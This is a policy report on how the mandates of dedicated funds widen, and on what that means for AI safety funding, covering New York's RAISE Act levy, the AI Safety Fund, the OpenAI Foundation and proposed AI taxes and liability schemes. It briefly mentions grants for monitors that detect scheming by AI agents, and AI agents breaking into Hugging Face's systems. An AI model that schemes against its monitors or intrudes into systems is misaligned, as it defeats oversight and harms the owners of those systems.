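# Mandate Expansion in Dedicated Funds for AI Safety and Catastrophic Risk

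## What dedicated funds are and how their mandates widen

A dedicated fund is money that a government or industry keeps separate from its general budget and reserves by charter for a stated purpose. The charter is the statute, deed or other founding document that sets out the fund's purpose, who pays into it, which claims it covers and how those claims are decided. Many dedicated funds get their income from a levy, which is a compulsory payment by a defined group. An earmark is the rule that ties this revenue to its use. For example, US fuel taxes go into the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads and bridges.

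Lawmakers have begun to apply dedicated funds to artificial intelligence, with laws and bills that make AI developers pay for oversight, safety research, compensation or social adjustment. In other fields, such funds have often come to pay for more than their founders intended. Mandate expansion is any lasting growth in what a fund pays for beyond its core purpose, meaning the use set out in its first charter. Mandate drift is expansion that happens gradually, without anyone openly deciding to change the purpose.

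Dedicated money is a large part of public finance. According to the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the US budget, 35 per cent of federal receipts went into trust funds in 2025. In a private trust, neither the trustee nor the beneficiary can alter the terms, but the federal government owns the assets of most of its trust funds and can change their purpose by passing a law. The label is often arbitrary. For example, one life insurance fund for veterans is called a trust fund, while another with much the same design is not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concludes in *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* (2020) that the label places no greater commitment on the government, though it can signal an intention to restrict the money and can influence later debates.

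### Why governments and industries create them

One reason for creating a dedicated fund is that it can be fairer to place the cost of a risk on the activity that causes it than on taxpayers at large. For example, a coal tax can pay for miners' lung disease, and a tax on each vaccine dose can pay for vaccine injuries.

Another advantage of a dedicated fund is readiness, because a fund with its own income does not have to argue for money every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trust Funds and the Budget* records the view that a trust fund lets one Congress commit later ones to a programme. Revenue from an ordinary tax carries no such assurance. In *Managing the Politics of Earmarked Health Taxes*, Smith and Hellowell (2023) cite an estimate that higher excise taxes could cut the health financing gap in low-income countries by $2.9 billion if half the proceeds went to health,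 and point out that this effect depends on the earmark.

Earmarking can also win consent, since people who distrust the government with another general tax may accept a charge whose use they can see. McCleary (1991), in *The Earmarking of Government Revenue*, a review of World Bank experience, lists this among the main arguments made by earmarking's few defenders. Industries have their own reason to consent, since a shared fund can turn an unpredictable liability into a regular bill.

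Funds of four types recur:

- A compensation fund pays people who have suffered a defined kind of loss, as the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program does.
- A regulator's fund covers the cost of oversight through an assessment, a levy that divides a body's costs among the firms it oversees. US national banks pay for their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, in this way.
- A research fund makes grants. California puts part of its cigarette tax into studies of tobacco-related disease.
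- A broad social or wealth fund serves the public in general. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax on AI companies, the subject of Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs.

The boundary of the mandate matters most in the narrower types of fund. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A fund with a remit this broad can hardly drift, because so little lies outside it, but payers can learn almost nothing from its charter about how their money will be spent.

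### What can grow

"Expanding" a fund can mean admitting new kinds of claim or claimant, taking on new kinds of spending, or collecting from new payers.

Growth in claims is the best-documented form of expansion. GAO's *Federal Compensation Programs* (2005) examined four US programmes for people injured by harmful substances: coal miners with black lung disease, people injured by vaccines, people exposed to radiation from uranium mining and atmospheric nuclear tests, and workers at nuclear weapons plants. All four had grown by admitting more categories of claimant, covering more medical conditions or adding benefits. Levies finance the coal and vaccine programmes, while general federal money pays for the radiation and weapons programmes. Mandates therefore expanded under both kinds of funding, and a charter that makes an industry pay does not by itself prevent expansion.

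The black lung programme is the most quoted case, but its original cost estimate and its later total cover different periods. In 1969 officials estimated that benefits would cost about $3 billion, assuming that the programme would end in 1976, when state workers' compensation schemes were to take over. By then it had paid a little over $4.5 billion, about 50 per cent more than forecast. By the end of fiscal year 2004 it had paid more than $41 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it after the original end date. GAO attributed the growth in cost to both the missed end date and the repeated amendments that raised benefits and added claimants, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

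A dedicated fund's mandate can widen to cover new kinds of spending. The Highway Trust Fund, for example, was created to pay for highways but now also supports the programmes of the Federal Transit Administration. This differs from opening a fund to new claimants with the same kind of loss, because the money now buys a different service.

A levy can be extended to new payers without changing the fund's purpose, at least at first, so a wider levy is not in itself mandate expansion. For example, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists among possible taxes on data centres an expansion of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telecommunications for rural and low-income customers, schools and libraries. But new payers bring new revenue, and they have some reason to ask for a share of the spending. General taxpayers often contribute too, though this gets little notice. Of the 13 federal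 accounts that GAO studied in 2020, 11 had recently received general revenue, and the law allows the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund to take repayable advances from the Treasury. Once taxpayers back a fund, the industry that pays the levy has less reason to resist a more generous mandate.

### How the change happens

A fund's mandate can be widened openly by formal amendment. A legislature changes the charter, opponents can see the proposal, and somebody can estimate its cost. The black lung amendments were made this way, which shows that publicity alone does not keep a mandate small.

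An administrator or a court can also widen a mandate by reading its existing wording more generously. The black lung programme covers miners who are totally disabled by the disease as a result of working in coal mines. An official who accepted weaker evidence of disability, or a looser link to the mine, would widen the fund without changing the statute. The Federal Communications Commission widened the Universal Service Fund in 2023, when it ruled that Wi-Fi on school buses served an educational purpose and so qualified for support. In 2025 a new majority reversed the ruling. Reinterpretation can widen or narrow a mandate quickly, so it is unreliable for anyone who depends on the money.

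Diversion leaves a fund's stated purpose unchanged but sends the money elsewhere. Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks was meant for preschool education, parks, libraries and recreation centres. Shughart and Smith (2020), in *The broken bridge of public finance*, cite the city controller's finding that nearly three-quarters of the revenue had gone into the general fund and only about 21 per cent to preschools. Those early figures come from a period when the city was holding back spending because of a lawsuit against the tax, so they may overstate how much money was permanently diverted.

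The way to prevent a fund's mandate from widening depends on how the widening happens. For example, a claims officer can approve claims generously even if the mandate is hard to amend, and defining loss precisely doesn't stop a finance ministry from borrowing the fund's balance.

### The incentives behind expansion

A mandate can widen without anyone acting in bad faith. Each step can be a sensible response to the one before, starting with a few quiet years in which the levy brings in more than the fund pays out in claims.

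A surplus in a dedicated fund can look like a mistake to correct, and the correction can loosen the fund's mandate. *Earmarked Taxation* (Bös, 1999) describes the German "waterpenny", a state tax on water users meant to compensate farmers for losses from environmental restrictions. When it became clear that the tax raised more than the compensation cost, the state dropped the earmark instead of cutting the rate. Swiss law puts surplus petrol tax into a special account for transport spending in later years. The Swiss rule shows that a surplus does not have to loosen a mandate if the charter specifies beforehand where the extra money goes.

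Unspent money attracts organised claimants. Admission to a fund may be worth a great deal to a sick miner or a town with a closed plant, while adding only a little to each payer's existing charge. Shughart and Smith discuss the argument that officials allocate revenue by weighing political gains against political costs, and consider social costs and benefits only so far as they affect votes. This argument fits a levy on coal or petrol, whose cost is spread over millions of customers, better than a levy on a handful of AI companies, which can organise at least as easily as any claimant.

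Claimants' strongest argument is often that nobody can prove what caused their loss. A lung disease, for example, does not show which employer was responsible. GAO found that claimants' difficulty in obtaining evidence was one reason some claims took years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Federal Compensation Programs for Physical Injury or Death* notes that programmes decide in various ways whether a condition is related to the exposure. A common answer is a presumption, a rule that treats the cause as proved once certain facts are shown, unless someone disproves it. A presumption spares deserving claimants from having to prove what they cannot, but it also admits some people whose illness had another cause. The next group, which narrowly fails to qualify, can then argue with some justification that its evidence is no worse.

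Meanwhile the rest of the budget may be short of money. The law generally requires US trust funds to invest their balances in Treasury securities, so the government has already borrowed the money. GAO's *Trust Fund FAQs* says some observers worried that trust fund surpluses were financing, and masking, deficits elsewhere. McCleary found that governments frequently withhold earmarked money or suspend earmarking altogether. Less visibly, a government can pay for an existing programme out of the fund and spend the freed general revenue on something else.

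After a catastrophe, politicians want to help within days, and using an existing fund with staff, money and a roughly suitable purpose is easier than passing a new law. The purposes they add to a fund in an emergency tend to stay. Shughart and Smith mention a "temporary" American telephone tax from the 1930s that lasted until 2006, and even then only part of it ended. Their evidence concerns taxes, not mandates, but wider mandates persist for a similar reason. By the time the emergency has passed, somebody depends on the money.

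### The economic case for and against earmarking

For most of the twentieth century, economists disliked earmarking. If a well-informed government spends each dollar where it does the most good, reserving some dollars for one use can only make its spending less effective. McCleary summarises the standard complaints: earmarked activities get too much money and others too little, budgets become rigid, legislatures lose discretion, and earmarks outlast their usefulness.

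In *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963), the economist James Buchanan challenged the assumption of a single wise planner and compared general financing with earmarking from a voter's point of view. His model has two public services, such as fire protection and policing. Under general financing, a budget authority fixes each service's share of the budget, so voters can buy the two only as a bundle. The median voter, whose preference lies in the middle and so decides a majority vote, chooses only the total. Under earmarking, the voter chooses the amount of each service together with the tax that pays for it.

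Suppose, for example, that the voter values the first dollar of fire protection at $1.50 and the first dollar of policing at $2. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching $1 at the fortieth dollar of fire protection and the sixtieth of policing. With separate taxes, the voter picks $40 for fire protection and $60 for policing, a total of $100. If the authority requires an equal split, the voter picks a total of about $103, which provides more fire protection and less policing than the voter would like. If it requires 30 per cent for fire and 70 per cent for police, the voter picks about $91. Buchanan showed more generally that moderate changes to the split raise total spending when they favour the service whose demand responds more strongly to price, and lower it when they favour the other.

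The model gives the best theoretical reason to care about mandate expansion. Earmarking helps voters because each charge pays for one thing. When a single-purpose fund acquires four more purposes, it becomes a small general budget, and voters must again judge several purposes as a bundle. The levy may still be worth paying, but the reason people accepted it no longer applies.

Later critics doubted that earmarking ever works this cleanly. Bös objected that the median voter does not decide alone, because somebody sets the agenda, one ministry collects the tax and another spends it, and each knows things that parliament does not. In his model, earmarking is the best policy less often than in the traditional single-planner model, and vote-seeking governments choose it more readily than welfare-seeking ones and accept inefficiently high costs. Shughart and Smith, who sympathise with Buchanan's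 aims, argue that politicians keep their promises while the public is watching a new tax and redirect the money when attention fades. *Hyping hypothecation*, from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, adds that when an earmarked tax merely tops up existing spending, outsiders usually cannot verify that it has changed anything.

The International Monetary Fund working paper *Case for Earmarked Taxes* (1988) used Colombia's experience to defend earmarking, arguing that the critics' worst fears need not come true. McCleary also looked at Colombia but concluded that earmarking had in general not worked very well. He would allow it only under restrictive conditions. The most promising case is what he calls strong earmarking, in which the same people pay for a service and benefit from it, and their willingness to pay shows how much of it to provide.

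A safety levy on AI developers is not strong earmarking, because the developers pay for creating a risk and most of the benefit goes to other people. McCleary gives the example of a liquor tax that finances schools, where the revenue doesn't measure how much education a country needs. Similarly, a levy on AI revenue would collect more as sales grew, whether or not the danger grew too. Such a levy has to be justified by fairness and readiness, and its size has to be based on an estimate of the need.

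### Funds for rare catastrophes

All these pressures are stronger for a fund that covers rare catastrophes. Suppose a fund collects $100 million a year against an event with a 2 per cent annual chance of happening. The chance that it will go 20 years without a claim is about two in three, and by then it would hold $2 billion before interest. The fund would be working as intended, but a legislator would see $2 billion sitting unused.

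Bös defines revenue as earmarked only if it does not exceed the cost of the purpose it serves, since any excess must be subsidising something else. A catastrophe fund fails this test in every year without a catastrophe. It can pass only when measured over decades, if its charter treats the reserve as part of the purpose.

Large balances are safe enough in some other funds. Pension funds for federal employees also collect money years before they spend it, but for particular people who know what they are owed and who vote. The future victims of a catastrophe do not know who they are, unlike the people who could use the balance today and the payers, who may reasonably ask for it back.

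The payers' influence creates the opposite danger, a mandate too narrow to be useful. Companies that will finance a fund have an incentive to ask for a short list of covered losses, a demanding standard of proof and a low cap on payments. If they get all three, the fund may collect money for years and then turn away most of the people it was supposed to help, while opponents of regulation or other compensation cite the fund as a reason not to act. The vaccine programme had approved 31 per cent of claims by 2004, the lowest share of the four programmes that GAO reviewed. Either strict rules or weak claims could explain that figure, so it does not show on its own that the mandate was too narrow.

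Research and oversight funds can also be too narrow, because the risk may change after the charter is written. A research brief from the International Centre for Tax and Development reports the criticism that earmarked funds cannot follow new priorities. Some widening therefore corrects a mandate that was too narrow. The programme for nuclear weapons workers at first left certain payments to state workers' compensation schemes, and Congress later moved those payments to the federal Department of Labor. The change substantially raised the expected cost but also gave the workers a single payer that could not pass their claims to someone else.

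## Funds for frontier AI risk and what their mandates allow

From 1 January 2027, New York will make the largest AI developers pay for their own oversight. AI companies and philanthropists have already put money into voluntary funds, members of Congress have proposed three large taxes on the industry, and legal scholars have suggested ways to cover the costs of an AI disaster. By far the largest sums in these plans would go to purposes other than safety.

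### Five questions to ask of a charter

A fund's name is a poor guide to what it can pay for. Five questions will find most of the openings in a mandate:

- Who pays? Companies watch a fund less closely when general taxpayers make up any shortfall.
- What does the purpose clause allow? Words such as "support" and "related" let in more than a closed list of uses does. If a charter has both a general purpose and a list, a reader needs to know whether the list is complete or only gives examples.
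- Who decides? Somebody has to interpret the purpose, and may gain from a generous reading.
- When does it end? A fund with no end date goes on until its opponents can assemble the votes to close it.
- What happens to unspent money? A surplus with no rule attached invites new claims.

A fund can be strict on one of these points and loose on another. New York's assessment, for example, has a narrow purpose but no ceiling.

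### New York's assessment on large developers

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026. The assessment was a late addition, absent from earlier versions of the bill and from California's similar law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

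Only large frontier developers pay toward the office that reviews safety incident reports, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines large frontier developers as companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

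The statute, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets out the levy in one sentence. The state's Department of Financial Services must assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act's obligations. A large developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

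New York's levy on AI developers pays only for administration, so it cannot support outside safety research or compensate anyone injured by an AI system. The Act also creates no private right to sue over violations, although it leaves victims' rights under other laws intact.

The wording still leaves much to the department's judgement. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the section does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and two developers pay for it, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $5 billion. Equal shares would cost each of them $6 million, while shares based on revenue would cost them $2 million and $10 million. "Indirect costs" could include part of what the department spends on rent, lawyers and computer systems, and somebody has to judge how large a part.

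The sentence also does not name the body whose expenses developers must cover. The natural reading is that they pay for a new oversight office inside the department, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adopts it. In November 2026, however, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If "administering" is read broadly, the levy could also cover some of that unit's work.

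The office's mandate could expand most through its power to add to the obligations it administers. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. More reports require more staff to read them, and developers pay for the staff, so their charges can rise without a legislative vote. The office has wide discretion within safety and transparency, but new requirements must be "consistent with the underlying purpose of this article", so it would struggle to justify, say, a retraining programme for displaced workers. California's law gives its agency no similar power, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

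The section that creates the assessment sets no ceiling, end date or rule for a surplus. Although the levy is meant only to recover costs, the department could bill developers on an estimate and then spend less. It would then have to choose between crediting them and keeping the difference. From 2028 the office must send a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. The report must include incident data and recommended changes to the law, but it need not cover the office's own spending. The few companies that pay the assessment may do more to limit costs than the law's provisions do.

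Lawmakers proposed giving the office more work before the levy had even taken effect. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, described its main provisions:

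- Developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated.
- Independent examiners, licensed by the state, would evaluate the companies' safety practices.
- The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research.

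If legislators put these duties into the same article of the law, large frontier developers would pay the cost of administering them under the present wording, without any change to the levy. Supporters have a serious case for the new duties. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. After AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to investigate.

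How much of RAISE Act 2.0 counts as expansion depends on which earlier version is taken to state the core purpose. The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, which the March amendments removed. The new bill would restore outside scrutiny in another form, and its power to limit computing would go further than either version. For the levy, the March version is the better starting point, because the December version had no levy.

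Congress could also end the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, which two House Republicans introduced in July 2026 with a Democrat among its co-sponsors, would set national standards for audits, incident reports and evaluations of catastrophic risk. The bill aims in part to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If a federal law displaced New York's obligations, the state's assessment would have little left to fund.

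### Two voluntary funds

The AI Safety Fund makes research grants and is funded by voluntary contributions. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies that founded the Forum as an industry body, and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund supports independent research that promotes responsible development of frontier models, reduces their risks to public safety and security, and makes standardised outside evaluations possible.

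Nearly all of that purpose concerns safety, but it covers many kinds of work. The fund made its first grants in 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 of over 100 applicants received a total of more than $5 million in a second round. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology received money to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools, a project that could equally suit a general cybersecurity fund. All of these grants fall within the mandate, and "safety and security" is broad enough to allow many more.

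The Meridian Institute, an organisation independent of the developers, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Forum then took over direct management, so the developers' own industry body now runs a fund for independent scrutiny of their models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security.

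This is a rare case of a fund narrowing its purpose. A narrower purpose limits drift, but it also makes the choice of administrator more important, because the administrator has to decide which bottlenecks are urgent. Developers might favour tools they need over research that could embarrass them. There is no sign of this in the second round, whose recipients include outside groups that test models for dangerous behaviour. But the fund invited those proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, so later grants will be a better test. The fund has announced no closing date. Unless donors add to it, it will end when the money runs out, leaving no surplus.

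The OpenAI Foundation has far more money and a far wider mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's financial restructuring in autumn 2025 gave the foundation access to large resources. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) announced that the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programmes. Some of this would count towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience.

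Even the AI resilience programme is only partly about frontier risk. It starts with three areas:

- the effect of AI on children and young people
- biosecurity, including both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks
- the safety of AI models, through independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

If the foundation split its $1 billion equally among the four programmes, and the resilience money equally among these three areas, model safety would receive about $83 million. The announcement doesn't require an equal split, so the amount could be much smaller.

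Including natural outbreaks makes practical sense because a system that detects a new virus early is useful whatever the virus's origin, and doctors may need to respond long before anyone knows that origin. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer tell from the biosecurity budget how much the foundation spends on risks from AI. A charter could address this by allowing shared defences but requiring separate accounts for work that only AI makes necessary.

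The foundation's board controls these choices, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience programme. The announcement set no end date for the programme and no minimum for model safety. In the same announcement, the foundation renamed "Health & Curing Diseases" as "Life Sciences & Curing Diseases", explaining that biology and medical research were central to curing disease. Its mission is so broad that it could make this change without amending its charter.

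### Three tax bills in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would spend mainly on workers. Kelly first proposed the fund in *AI for America*, a policy plan from autumn 2025, to prepare workers for an economy with AI and to improve energy and water infrastructure. Congress would make the spending mandatory instead of appropriating it each year, and so would lose a regular occasion to ask whether the fund has kept to its purpose.

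Kelly introduced a bill in September 2026 that would finance an "AI Horizon Fund" by taxing digital advertising revenue, the use of AI and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Congress would also provide $30 billion to start the fund, which would repay the Treasury over time. General taxpayers would therefore bear the risk that the new taxes raise less than expected. As of 25 September, the bill had no co-sponsors.

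The bill's purpose clause covers "economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits", along with "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". Roll Call describes much more specific uses, including grants for training people in jobs that depend on human judgement or physical presence, support for small businesses, and unemployment benefits of at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks. None of these uses concerns the safety of AI models, but the purpose clause is broad enough that research into dangerous models, or payments to their victims, could easily count as mitigating harms.

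Unemployment benefits could also leave no money for the fund's other programmes. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over 26 weeks. If the fund paid the whole benefit, its $30 billion of starting money would run out after about 1.5 million such workers. If it only topped up existing unemployment insurance, it could help more people. A council of AI experts, including people from labour, higher education and workforce training, would oversee the fund and face the hardest choices in a recession, when claims rise and taxable profits may fall.

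Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would raise far more. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, and new companies would do the same on reaching that size. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year for direct payments to the public and other measures to raise living standards, such as health care, education and housing. At the estimated value, this comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

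These uses could absorb almost any amount of money, so the fund is more likely to run short than to have a surplus. It could not sell its shares. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters in June 2026 that the payments would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. If the companies paid dividends of 1 per cent, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, a fifth of the planned amount. The bill's one firm exclusion is a ban on using the fund to bail out AI companies. Like Kelly's bill, it had no co-sponsors in late September.

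Sanders's bill addresses safety mainly through control of the companies. A seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. One member would need expertise in AI safety, and another would represent public safety interests. The president would nominate the members from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

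The commission could therefore do a great deal for safety without spending money on it. But it would have a conflict of interest, because voting to delay a profitable but dangerous model could reduce the dividends that fund people's annual cheques. The bill's five goals do not settle whether safety or payments should take priority, and millions of recipients would notice a smaller cheque before they noticed any reduction in risk. Separating the people who vote the shares from those responsible for the payments would reduce the pressure to protect dividends.

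The token tax that Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026 would rise with unemployment. Osmonbekov explains that major AI companies would pay the greater of a tax on the value of their tokens and a tax on revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. The rates start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue when unemployment is 5 per cent or less. At those rates, a company with tokens worth $10 billion and taxable revenue of $8 billion would pay the revenue tax of $240 million, because the token tax would be $200 million.

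If the purpose is to create jobs, a tax rate that follows unemployment matches revenue to need better than a flat tax would. But a safety failure, such as an AI-enabled attack, could kill many people without changing the unemployment rate, and the tax would then raise no extra money. The starting rates apply even when unemployment is low, so the tax would bring in revenue before any wave of job losses, and the bill's broad remit would give Congress many ways to spend it.

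Other senators have proposed taxes with similar aims. Ron Wyden would create an excise tax and change the tax treatment of AI data centres, with part of the revenue going to displaced workers. Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly according to the energy their data centres use, and investing the proceeds in workers. These proposals respond to widespread worry about jobs. Anyone hoping they will also finance safety research should ask for a fixed share in the text, because safety would otherwise compete with unemployment benefits and child care, which have much larger constituencies.

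### Paying for a catastrophe

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that states recover the public costs of AI harms from the companies that contributed most to them. The proposal is based on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act. Under that law, companies responsible for more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions must pay a proportional share of the state's climate costs, whether or not they were negligent. An AI version could bill developers for public money spent on recovering from cyberattacks, and bill large corporations that adopt AI quickly for part of the cost of the resulting unemployment.

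The state is the claimant in this plan, so injured people would benefit only as far as the state chose to spend money on them. The plan is also broad from the start, since it covers both cyberattacks and unemployment and charges different companies for each. The amount developers owe would depend on an estimate, so a change of method could double it without any change to the charter. For example, if a state spends $200 million recovering from cyberattacks, developers owe $60 million if its experts attribute 30 per cent of the damage to AI, and $120 million if they attribute 60 per cent.

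Frazier acknowledges that tracing attacks to AI is a big assumption, and considers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay, just as car makers do not pay for accidents that drivers cause. Frazier replies that car makers are liable for defective designs, and that a developer that cannot make a model resistant to serious misuse should not release it. The comparison is persuasive where a known safeguard would have stopped an attack, but weaker where nobody knows how to build the safeguard, because a court could not then compare the model with a safer design. Vermont's approach also raises the question of whether a state can fairly charge companies for conduct that was legal at the time.

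In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the AI company that caused it and leave many victims unpaid. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Friedman would make the other frontier AI companies cover the damages that the responsible company cannot pay. Each would owe a share according to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. US states use a similar arrangement to protect the customers of failed insurers.

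Under an after-the-event levy, companies pay only once a loss has occurred. If a company caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $40 billion, three other companies with riskiness in the ratio 3:2:1 would cover the remaining $60 billion by paying $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. The levy builds up no balance in years without a loss, so a legislature has nothing to borrow and new claimants have nothing to request. Companies would also have a reason to watch each other's safety practices, because each could end up paying for another's mistake.

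The mandate is narrow because it depends on liability that a court has already established, which also limits its usefulness. As Friedman recognises, the other companies owe nothing if victims cannot prove that a developer was liable. Even if victims can prove it, the companies might not have enough money to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than AI companies could raise quickly, and a disaster on that scale could damage their finances just when victims needed payment.

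The mandate is most open to expansion through its trigger, the condition that must be met before the fund pays. In Friedman's simplest version, the fund pays only after the responsible company has exhausted its own ability to pay. This keeps companies careful, since they lose everything before anyone helps, but it could destroy a company that was close to an important safety advance or push its technology into the hands of a less careful buyer. Friedman therefore considers other triggers, including a fixed sum and a decision by a public authority. A fixed sum is hard to reinterpret, but an authority could come under pressure after every large accident to declare it serious enough, and a scheme for rare catastrophes might become ordinary insurance for the industry.

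Companies might respond by insuring one another. Friedman points to large US law firms, which compete for clients but have formed mutual insurers, which are owned by the firms they insure. An AI mutual could charge riskier companies more and offer extra cover to those that adopt more safety practices. Unlike shared residual liability, it would probably hold reserves. Member ownership would protect these reserves from a finance ministry, but members could still vote for lower contributions or narrower cover.

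### Broad from the start

A fund may have a wide purpose because it was set up that way. The OpenAI Foundation, the three tax bills and Frazier's superfund all began with broad aims. If the token tax pays for elder care, that will be what its sponsors intended. The black lung programme, by contrast, began narrow and widened later. For anyone who wants a fund to concentrate on catastrophic risk, the time to object to a broad purpose is while legislators are still drafting it, because afterwards there is no narrower commitment to enforce.

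New York's assessment and the AI Safety Fund both began with narrow purposes. So far the AI Safety Fund has narrowed its purpose further, while New York's legislators are considering a large addition to the work the assessment pays for. Both are too young to show whether AI funds broaden their purposes as older funds have.

| Fund or proposal, late 2026 | Who pays | What the money is for | How much concerns AI safety | Who decides | Limits on time and balance |
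|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York assessment (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Cost of administering the RAISE Act | All, through oversight | Department of Financial Services and its AI office | No ceiling, end date or surplus rule in the assessment section |
| AI Safety Fund (operating) | AI companies and philanthropists, voluntarily | Research grants | Nearly all | Frontier Model Forum | Spending what remains of its original money |
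| OpenAI Foundation (operating) | The foundation's own resources | Disease, jobs, AI resilience, communities | One of three areas within AI resilience, plus part of biosecurity | Foundation board | No end date announced |
| AI Horizon Fund (Senate bill) | Technology companies, with $30 billion of starting money from the Treasury | Training, small business, unemployment benefits | None of the main listed uses | Expert council | Starting money repayable over time |
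| AI sovereign wealth fund (Senate bill) | Large AI companies, in stock | Direct payments, health care, education, housing | Little of the spending, but the fund's votes can block harmful decisions | Seven commissioners | Pays out 5 per cent of value a year and cannot sell shares |
| Token tax (House bill) | Major AI companies | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care | None of the main uses | Congress sets the uses and a formula sets the rates | Rates rise with unemployment |
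| AI Superfund (academic proposal) | AI developers and large corporate users | Public costs of cyberattacks and unemployment | Recovery from harm, only partly from safety failures | State government | Recovers costs after harm occurs |
| Shared residual liability (academic proposal) | Other frontier AI companies | Catastrophic damages that the responsible company cannot pay | All, through compensation and incentives | Courts, a formula and possibly a public authority | No standing balance |

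## Defining which losses the fund will pay for

No AI fund in operation pays people whom an AI system has injured. Anyone who designs such a fund will have to write a claims definition, the part of the charter that sets out who can claim, for what loss and on what evidence. The US black lung benefits programme, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund and the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program show that small changes to this wording can cost billions of dollars. General taxes, not a levy, pay for the September 11th fund.

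### What the definition has to settle

The triggering event is what must happen before anyone can claim. For the September 11th fund, it is a set of attacks on one day, so the number of people exposed cannot grow. For black lung benefits, it is work in a coal mine, which creates new claimants as long as mining continues. Releasing an AI model could likewise keep creating claimants, because people may use or misuse the model for years.

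The charter must also list the kinds of loss it covers, and drafters often leave out real losses to keep the cost predictable. In *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*, Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo (2023) explain that a miner's relatives cannot claim for their own illnesses, even if they breathed in coal dust while washing the miner's clothes. Railway workers and people who live near mines cannot claim either. The September 11th fund pays for cancer but not for mental illness.

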